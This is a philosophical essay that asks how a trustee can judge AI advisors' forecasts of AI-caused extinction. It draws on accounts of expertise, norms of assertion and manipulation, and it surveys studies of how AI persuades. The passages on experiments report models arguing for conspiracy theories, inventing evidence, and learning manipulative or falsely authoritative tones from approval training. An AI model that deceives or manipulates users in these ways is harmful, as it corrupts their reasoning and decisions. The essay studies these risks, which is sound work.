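Arguments can help a novice in two ways. The novice may see directly that the premises are true and support the conclusion, though this is difficult when only experts can judge the premises. Or the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first knows more. This inference is nearly worthless when the expert is an AI system, because a language model can answer almost any objection fluently, whichever side it is defending. Goldman already considered quick, smooth replies a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled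 debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Checking premises directly still works, because the trustee can look some of them up and an AI advisor can explain technical ones until an outsider can check them.

The trustee could also put the question to five AI systems and see whether they agree. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second opinion adds anything. If experts X and Y both endorse a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is:

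(chance X endorses it if true / chance X endorses it if false) × (chance Y agrees with X if true / chance Y agrees with X if false)

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y is exactly as reliable as X. In the extreme case, a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand disciples is no better evidence than the guru's belief alone.

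Suppose that each of five AI systems would endorse a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. One endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2, and five independent ones have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32, which should move a listener from 50% to about 97%. But the systems may all be repeating one view that was common in their training data, and that view may be no more reliable than a single system. In that case, the five endorsements together have a ratio of 2, and the listener should move only to about 67%.

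| Chance that all five repeat one shared view | Likelihood ratio of five endorsements | Listener's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 97% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

For the second row, the chance of five endorsements is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6⁵ = 0.130 if the claim is true, and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ = 0.032 if it is false. Even a 10% chance that the systems share a source removes most of the evidence, because five systems are much more likely to agree on a false claim by repeating one source's mistake than by each making the mistake independently.

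These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure how often real systems share errors about 2100. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models, so the trustee should not assume that the systems are independent. Goldman does not assume this even for human experts, since people in one field have often learned from the same few teachers, though they can at least run separate experiments. Agreement between AI systems would mean more if one of them had used different data or had tested the conclusion against objections the others had not considered.

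Credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. An AI system has test scores instead of degrees. These scores can show that it is an expert on what Goldman calls the secondary questions in a field, such as what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. But nobody knows enough to certify it as an expert on a primary question such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

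Interests and biases are easier for a novice to investigate, and the trustee can check them without waiting for 2100. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests can also distort an honest expert's judgement, so the trustee has reason to check for them even without suspecting a lie.

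An insider's bias is often hard to tell from knowledge, as a survey by the AI company Anthropic illustrates. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what US adults and Anthropic's staff expected from AI. Among staff, 91% thought that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups disagreed much less about what AI could already do.

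The staff may know more. They seem to get more out of AI at work. 59% of them said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But they also work for a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed a registration statement with the US securities regulator, which companies do before selling shares to the public. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take a job at an AI company. All three explanations predict the same gap, so the survey results don't distinguish between them. We will at least know the answer about Nobel-level discoveries by 2030.

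Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He imagines a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not judge it, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to. Novices who see astronomers repeatedly get such claims right can infer that astronomers know something they don't. The trustee will not live to see 2130, but can reasonably trust an astronomer's forecast for that year because the same method has already predicted many other eclipses. A forecast of extinction by 2100 is harder to trust, partly because the date is far away but also because no method of forecasting extinction has passed a comparable test.

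The trustee can therefore still use some of Goldman's five sources of evidence: the premises that can be checked, test scores as evidence that the adviser knows the literature, and whatever is known about its maker's interests. This evidence may show that one adviser is careless or biased, but not that either figure is right.

### What may be said flatly

For the speaker, the problem is what an honest advisor may say. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson defended the knowledge norm. Ichikawa's *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion* (2024) states it as a rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. A standard argument for the norm uses lotteries. Someone with one ticket in a million should not say "this ticket has lost" before hearing the result, even though it almost certainly has. The norm explains why, since the ticket holder does not know that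 it has lost.

Forecasters of rare catastrophes are in much the same position. Under the knowledge norm, a superforecaster who gives AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance may call it very unlikely but should not say flatly that it won't happen.

In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Lackey proposed a weaker rule, that speakers should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe, and partly because it is reasonable. Her example is Stella, a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the evidence but cannot bring herself to believe the claim, so she does not know that it is true. She still seems to be doing her job properly. This rule is easier to apply to an AI advisor, because people can ask whether the evidence supports a claim without first deciding whether the system has beliefs. An advisor that puts the risk of extinction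 from AI at 6% could not say that AI will cause extinction. The rule might allow it to say that AI will not, but philosophers disagree about whether a high probability is enough to make a belief reasonable.

Predictions may have a lower standard than assertions. In *Iffy Predictions and Proper Expectations* (2014), Matthew Benton and John Turri argue that predicting is a different act from asserting, with a standard tied to what the speaker may properly expect. A football fan can predict a win without knowing that her team will win. But a listener may not notice the difference when both use the word "will". Even by this standard, an advisor that thinks extinction has a 6% chance cannot properly predict it, because it is much more likely not to happen.

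Dilip Ninan examines a related puzzle in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future* (2022). Suppose a colleague says on Monday that she is flying to Paris on Wednesday. On Tuesday it sounds fine to say "She'll be in Paris tomorrow." On Thursday, if nobody has heard anything more, "She was in Paris yesterday" sounds too confident, although the evidence is the same. Ninan's explanation is that people can lose knowledge just by moving through time. Whatever the explanation, listeners seem to accept unhedged statements about the future more readily than about the past. An advisor could correct for this by imagining speaking in 2101 with only today's evidence, and asking whether it would be acceptable to say that the event had happened. This test goes beyond Ninan's argument.

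None of these norms was written for AI advisors, but together they suggest that an advisor may state flatly what a study found, what a group of forecasters said, and what a well-tested method predicts, such as the date of an eclipse. It should give only probabilities for catastrophes caused by AI and for AI reaching some new ability by a given date. It should also say "My estimate is 6%, and the median superforecaster in 2022 said 0.38%" rather than "The risk is 6%," which sounds like a measurement and claims more than the advisor can support.

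### Adviser or authority

Linda Zagzebski argues that when an authority tells people something, its word should replace their own reasons instead of being added to them. To see the appeal, suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a patient answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in six of every seven disagreements. A patient who sometimes overrules the doctor, without a special reason to do so in those cases, will usually make things worse.

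Lackey objects that setting aside one's own reasons in favour of an authority's view leaves people defenceless when the authority is badly wrong. If an otherwise reliable pastor told a parishioner that women are inherently inferior to men, she would have to set aside every reason she has for thinking him wrong. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Lackey proposes that experts should act as advisers, not authorities. The listener treats an adviser's opinion as evidence, often strong evidence, and weighs it with everything else she knows.

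The case for treating an AI system as an adviser, rather than as an authority to defer to, is especially strong for claims about 2100. The argument for deferring to a doctor depends on knowing that the doctor is right more often than the patient. Nobody can know that an AI's long-range forecasts are right more often than those of the person it advises. A trustee who receives such a forecast therefore has no good argument for setting their own reasons aside.

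But an adviser has more ways to steer a listener than an authority who gives only a number. A trustee who hears only "6%" will change their estimate only as far as they trust the speaker. If the adviser also gives skilfully chosen arguments, many of which only an expert could judge, the trustee may change it much further and believe they made up their own mind.

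## What makes persuasion manipulative

An adviser that gives reasons can persuade the trustee fairly, for example by accurately summarising a survey of experts, or unfairly, for example by inventing one. Many other ways of arguing for a forecast are harder to judge, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rationally persuasive AI outputs from manipulative ones. Both are likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs rely on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative outputs exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

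Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth, for instance by describing real plane crashes to keep somebody off a flight. Coercion, by contrast, leaves the victim only one acceptable option and relies on the victim being rational enough to take it.

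Nudging means changing how a choice is presented, without making threats or removing options, usually to help people choose better. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders point out that every choice has to be presented somehow, and an AI advisor does have to mention one fact before another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that a man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

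The outcome of persuasion does not determine whether it is manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example in which rational persuasion leads to harm, where someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate process harm from outcome harm. They hold that manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. In their experiments, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

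El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client about their body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

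### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence. People cannot resist an influence they have not noticed and could not easily notice. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. AI researchers still use versions of this account. For example, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), AI manipulation means covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective.

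But people often manipulate others openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim, and people usually notice guilt trips too. AI also raises the opposite problem, that too much is hidden. Carroll and colleagues note that users may not know how a system makes decisions, how it was trained, or even that it is operating, and that it is unclear which of these matters. If not knowing any one of them were enough to make a system's influence manipulative, almost every answer from a chat system would count as manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also disputes the claim that manipulation always takes away people's autonomy, and argues that only experiments can show whether manipulative technology does so.

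The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people faulty mental states: false beliefs, emotions that do not suit the situation, or too much attention to what matters less. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Noggle defines "faulty" by the manipulator's own view, so someone who sincerely passes on a mistake is not manipulating anyone.

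*Interpersonal Manipulation* (Klenk) offers a counterexample. A politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Klenk regards this as manipulation, but the voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, so their beliefs are not faulty. Noggle's defenders could deny that the politician manipulated anyone. Emotional blackmail is harder for them to dismiss, because a husband who says "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself" need not be causing any false belief. Noggle's newer account (2025) covers such pressure by treating manipulation as causing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. It is still unclear whether pressure always causes a mistake.

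On another view, manipulators do not care whether their listeners reason well. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Klenk calls it negligent influence, because manipulators do not choose their methods for how well they show people real reasons. For example, a politician may use good arguments because they win votes, and would presumably use bad ones if those won more.

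This account explains the politician, but listeners cannot always use it to identify a manipulator. Two advisers could give the trustee the same sound argument, word for word, and only the indifferent one would be a manipulator. The trustee would learn as much from either and could not tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that accounts of this kind need to specify which reasons a manipulator fails to track, because there are many notions of a reason, including moral and self-interested ones.

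*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms by a statement's effect on the listener, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, after seeing all the relevant publicly available information and having enough time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to the listener's choices. Tarsney does not assume that people reason well in these conditions. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly create, so that nobody has to decide which beliefs are justified. If the standard required that decision, he warns, an AI system might hide evidence about vaccine side effects to promote a justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

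With small probabilities, the verdict can depend on how the distance is measured. Suppose that the trustee starts at 0.2% and would endorse 2% in semi-ideal conditions, and that an AI advisor talks them up to 3.9%. In percentage points, the trustee is now slightly further away (1.9 points instead of 1.8), so the advisor has deceived them. But Tarsney also suggests a standard statistical measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a credence p, it is

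0.02 × ln(0.02 / p) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / (1 − p))

which is the average penalty in logarithmic score for believing p if 2% is right. It falls from 0.028 to 0.006, so by this measure the advisor has helped.

A more serious objection is that Tarsney's definition ignores how a belief came about. If an invented survey moves the trustee from 0.5% to 2%, then under this definition the trustee has been deceived about the survey but not about extinction. People may also endorse different answers in semi-ideal conditions. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to those conditions than most people ever will, yet the typical superforecaster finished with an estimate of 0.38% and the typical expert with 3%. An argument that moved everyone to 2% would take the superforecasters further from the answer they settled on, but would bring an expert who had started at 6% closer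 to 3%.

### Manipulation without intentions

An AI advisor's developers may not intend it to manipulate anyone, and philosophers disagree about whether the advisor itself can intend anything. Carroll and colleagues explain how it could still learn to manipulate people. It might imitate manipulative passages in its training text. If it is trained on human approval, it might also learn to do whatever wins that approval. For instance, an authoritative tone may fool raters even when the information is wrong. Long-range forecasts make this problem worse because raters can't check them against the outcome in time.

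Carroll and colleagues list four features that a definition of AI manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. One way to look for intent is to change what a behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If an advisor switched to fear when flattery stopped working, that would be evidence that it was planning to influence the user. A definition without intent would include accidents, such as something the system tried only once while exploring.

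Tarsney replies that describing a system as if it had intentions raises most of the same difficulties as saying that it has them. A system's behaviour might fit no coherent aim but still push people consistently in one direction. Human manipulation may not require conscious intent either. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. They feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan has manipulated them, although she never consciously meant to.

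Requiring intent would also mean that AI systems, if they have no intentions, can neither manipulate people nor rationally persuade them. Under Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition, a rational persuader must intend the listener to adopt a view because of the reasons given. The trustee would still have no way to tell a fair argument from an unfair one. It is more useful to classify what the advisor writes, as El-Sayed and colleagues do, and to hold the advisor's developer responsible. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems, even when those systems act unpredictably.

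### Four speakers

Invented cases about a single forecast make the accounts easier to compare. Suppose that a fair reading of today's evidence gives a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and that four speakers want the trustee to pay for work to prevent it.

- The indifferent advocate gives a sound argument for 2% but does not care whether it is true, and would have argued for 0.1% if that had paid better.
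- The storyteller honestly says 2% and adds a vivid story about a ruined future.
- The selective speaker says only true things, but chooses facts that all make the risk look high.
- The overconfident believer is sincere, but talks as if the evidence had settled a question on which it is thin and disputed.

The table shows whether each speaker is manipulating or, in Tarsney's terms, either deceiving or manipulating the trustee.

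| Speaker | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons | Semi-ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent advocate | Only if a hidden motive is enough | No | Yes | Usually not |
| Storyteller | Only if the trustee does not notice the story's effect | Only if the speaker wants excessive fear | Depends on why the speaker tells it | Depends on where the trustee ends up |
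| Selective speaker | Yes, unless the selection is obvious | Yes, if the speaker expects a distorted view | Yes, if the speaker chose the facts for their effect | Usually |
| Overconfident believer | Probably not | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the trustee becomes too sure |

The indifferent advocate does the same thing as Klenk's politician, but on a different subject. A speaker can, however, be neutral about a conclusion and still care how people reason about it. For example, a teacher may explain a theory she rejects by choosing the arguments that best show her students why others accept it. On Klenk's account, she is not manipulating them.

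Tarsney's two definitions can give different results in the storyteller's case. The trustee might still put the risk at 2% but give far more money than they would endorse after calm reflection. The storyteller would then have manipulated the trustee's choice without deceiving them about the risk.

The selective speaker is usually manipulative on all four accounts. One exception is a speaker who announces that they are presenting only one side. Another is a speaker who tells alarming facts to a trustee who has heard only reassuring ones, since those facts may bring the trustee closer to a balanced view.

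The accounts disagree most about persuaders who sincerely believe what they say but are overconfident. Sincerity is a good defence against the charge of lying, but it does not help a trustee who has moved the whole grant budget on thin evidence. With an AI advisor, it may not make sense to ask whether it is sincere, so a standard for such advisors cannot depend only on motives.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of which is always required. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. The trustee can take her advice, because knowing what is wrong with an adviser's argument matters more to them than knowing whether it counts as manipulation.

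### Judging persuasion before the outcome

For a forecast about 2100, the trustee also needs to be able to spot the problem without knowing the outcome. The following argument borrows from the published accounts but goes beyond them.

1. The trustee will not find out whether AI causes extinction by 2100 in time to use the answer.
2. So nobody can identify manipulation about this question by waiting to see whether it left the trustee with a false belief.
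3. Some persuasion about the question is manipulative all the same. An adviser who invents a survey has manipulated the trustee whether or not extinction follows.
4. People must therefore identify manipulation from facts that are available now.
5. The most useful of these facts are how the speaker produced the belief, and how well the belief fits the evidence available today.

If these premises are right, the trustee should judge persuasion about 2100 by its process and by its fit with present evidence.

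The second premise would hold even for somebody who lived to see 2100, because a credence of 2% is compatible with either outcome. The trustee can still detect some deception today, for example by checking whether a cited survey exists. An adviser who privately estimates 1% but says 6% is also being deceptive, whatever happens later, but proving it would require evidence of what the adviser thinks.

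The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. One could instead identify manipulation by the harm it does, as some laws partly do. But the trustee cannot check whether moving the grant did harm, because that depends on what would have happened if the grant had not moved. One could also look to the speaker's intention, which exists at the time of the conversation. Good evidence of intention helps explain how a speaker chose their methods. But such evidence is hard to get for an AI system, and looking for bad intentions would miss the speaker who is sincere but overconfident.

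Judging whether persuasion is manipulative requires checking both the process and how well the trustee's resulting credence fits the evidence. The invented survey might happen to leave the trustee at exactly the credence that the real evidence supports, so only the process shows what was wrong. An adviser might also use only accurate facts and valid arguments and still leave the trustee far too sure, in which case the poor fit is the warning sign.

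Likelihood ratios can describe the fit. If the trustee starts at 1% and the adviser presents evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the trustee's odds should move from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. If they end up at 10%, their odds are 1:9, which is the same as 11:99. Their odds have risen by a factor of 11, but the evidence justifies only a factor of 2. Something else must account for the rest, such as the adviser's tone, a frightening story, or a mistake by the trustee. Finding out which requires looking at how the adviser argued.

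By this standard, the selective speaker fails on process, because the facts were chosen to give a distorted picture. The overconfident believer fails on fit, because nobody should be that sure. The indifferent advocate's one sound argument passes. But a speaker who does not care about the truth has no reason to keep choosing sound arguments, so the trustee should be slower to trust that speaker's next argument. The storyteller is harder to judge, because a frightening story can distort the trustee's understanding or improve it.

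### Disputed evidence and reasonable fear

One objection is that people disagree about the evidence just as much as about the forecast. After months of argument, the tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. If nobody can say which credence fits the evidence, judging an adviser by that standard may just mean choosing a side. Tarsney similarly worries that whoever decides which beliefs are justified will end up imposing their own.

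Fit with the evidence can rule out some claims, even though, as the objection says, it cannot single out one number. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.4% or 3% can agree that a study the adviser cited does not exist or found the opposite of what the adviser claimed, that the adviser left out a well-known counterargument, or that informed people disagree. An adviser who says that every serious researcher accepts 2% has therefore misrepresented the evidence, even if 2% is the best estimate. The overconfident believer makes the same kind of mistake, and the trustee can discover it without settling on a number.

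This answer leaves a gap that a company could exploit. If estimates from 0.4% to 3% are all defensible, its AI advisor could always give the figure that suits the company without contradicting the evidence. The trustee would need to know how the advisor arrived at its figure and whether it would have given the same one if the company's interests had been the opposite, and a single conversation will rarely reveal that.

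Another objection is that a standard built around evidence may treat every strong feeling as a sign of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that good decisions can draw on relevant emotions. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average. A trustee who reads "2%" and feels nothing may not have understood the figure, and the storyteller might be helping them understand it.

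The objection is correct, but it does not justify every frightening story. A story about a ruined future can help the trustee picture the outcome that has a 2% chance of happening, but it gives them no reason to think that the chance is higher. If a story that contains no new evidence raises the trustee's estimate to 10%, it has distorted their view of the probability, even if the fear is appropriate.

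Fear can also distort the budget decision even if the estimated probability stays at 2%. If the grant would otherwise pay for vaccines, the children who would miss them deserve the trustee's sympathy too. A fair storyteller would describe them as vividly as the ruined future, or describe both plainly. Even then, people don't agree on how to judge how much fear a 2% chance of extinction deserves, so some uses of emotion will remain disputed even when everyone agrees on the facts.

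## How AI changes minds and whether truth has an advantage

If the trustee has to judge an adviser by how it argues, it would help to know whether any way of arguing favours the truth. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) that logical debate does. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. He considered debate asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right has better evidence. Debate should therefore favour that side on average, though it may still lose a particular debate.

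A persuasion method's truth advantage is how much further it moves people toward true claims than toward false ones. Researchers can measure it by having the same persuader argue for both kinds of claim and comparing how far listeners move. If listeners move equally far, the method's success in persuading them is no evidence that a claim is true. Researchers need to know which claims are true to run this test, so they cannot run it on forecasts about 2100. Nearly all the evidence is about political opinions, trivia or conspiracy theories instead.

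### Facts, or things that look like facts

The largest study of how AI persuades is Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

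*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. But training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 51% more convincing, according to the London School of Economics summary *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. The most persuasive conversations were full of facts and evidence. The researchers checked nearly half a million of the models' claims and found that the more information a model included, the less accurate it tended to be. A company that rewarded its AI advisor for changing minds could therefore make it less accurate without meaning to.

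*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The strongest of these people were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged a few messages with a persuader, and rated their agreement again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, or 6.0 points when the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment.

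The researchers then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their old conversations. Separately, they made the AI write at human speed and length. The table uses the second analysis.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
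| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive the debaters were. Restricting the AI removed its whole lead over coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a short time. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted AI made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims were helping too.

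Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

These results do not prove that the number of claims is what matters, because the restriction changed speed, length and content at once. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the possible causes more directly. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with an AI that tried to talk them out of it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants began at about 82 on a 0–100 scale of belief.

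| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants thought they were in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without evidence or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single written message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Friendliness, back-and-forth and appearing neutral therefore seem to matter much less than giving people reasons.

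The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims but were at least as effective, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that volume alone persuades. Perhaps most of the persuasion comes from a few facts that address a person's own reasons, and a political conversation needs more claims because the persuader does not know which will matter. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about six points, so volume could still have a moderate effect.

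AI seems to persuade mostly by offering reasons, which is partly good news for the trustee because a listener can in principle examine them. But a made-up reason looks like a real one to someone who cannot check it during the conversation.

### Arguing for and against the same claim

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total, that tested whether false reasons persuade people as well as true ones. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. A later fact-check rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true, so when the AI argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth.

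The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

| AI system | Belief change when arguing against | Belief change when arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
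| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy instruction, truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o moved people about as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them, and the newer models differed in which direction worked better. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, but the pooled ratings from all four experiments favoured the arguments against.

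By contrast, when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory in the fourth experiment, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The truth advantage there came from which side the model argued, since participants were no better at spotting falsehoods than anyone else in the study.

Two results do suggest that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. A few people seem to give up the idea when they see very strong evidence, and false arguments rarely have that effect. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory had a much larger effect on what participants said they would post on social media than arguments for it did. Participants may have been more careful about what they would say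 in public than about what they believed.

A foundation's trustees also have to defend their views to one another, so some of this caution might carry over to a board meeting. But people are cautious about posting a conspiracy theory partly because others may show that it is false, and nobody can do that with an estimate for 2100.

### Two-week forecasts

At least one such test has included real forecasts. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers could win bonuses for accuracy, and human persuaders could win bonuses for persuading them.

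People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. The AI raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. The fall was slightly larger than the rise, but the difference could be due to chance.

Whether honest or deceptive AI has the larger effect also depends on the scale. On the factual questions alone, people got about 80% right without help, 94% with an honest AI and 60% with a deceptive one. The deceptive AI had the larger effect in percentage points, but people had less room to improve than to get worse. The honest AI had the larger effect on the odds of a right answer, multiplying them by about four, while the deceptive one divided them by about 2.7. Anyone who reports a truth advantage therefore needs to say which scale they used.

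Eighteen of the quiz's 54 questions were forecasts for two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer or whether the S&P 500 stock index would close higher. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers gave persuaders the trend of the previous two weeks and treated it as the right answer. The trend matched the outcome on 14 of the 18.

Schoenegger and colleagues report results for the whole quiz and for the quiz without forecasts (facts only), but not for forecasts alone. The last row of the table gives rough estimates for forecasts. Forecasts made up a third of the average quiz, so each estimate is three times the overall result minus twice the result for facts. For example, 3 × 88.6 − 2 × 94.0 = 77.8.

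| Questions | Agreed with the AI when it argued for the right answer or the trend | Agreed when it argued for the opposite | Total above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 45.7% | 34 |
| Facts only | 94.0% | 40.0% | 34 |
| Forecasts only | about 78% | about 57% | about 35 |

The last column shows how much influence the AI had. If it had none, the two percentages would add up to 100, because everyone who picks one of two answers rejects the other. By this measure, the AI had about as much influence on forecasts as on facts. For human persuaders, the same calculation gives about 18 for facts and 26 for forecasts.

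The AI could get a majority to forecast against the trend but not to accept a false fact. This was because many people already knew the facts and could resist a false answer, while few had firm views about the weather in two weeks. Most people know even less about what to expect in 2100, so prior knowledge would probably protect them less.

The forecasting figures show only that an AI can greatly shift people's views, in either direction, on a question whose answer nobody knows yet. They do not measure whether truth has an advantage, because an AI that argues for the trend is not necessarily arguing for the truth. A mild January, for example, can make a sensible forecast wrong.

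### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the AI to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its success at debunking them about the same. This is the most encouraging result from those experiments, because developers could add such an instruction to an AI advisor with very little effort.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations it tried to promote the theory, but had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

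Both depend on the model being able to tell which claims are false. A model can do this for a conspiracy theory about the moon landings because people have spent decades collecting evidence against it. An AI advisor discussing extinction by 2100 could check a forecast's premises but not its conclusion, so there would be no equivalent of the conversations in which the facts led the model to reverse its position.

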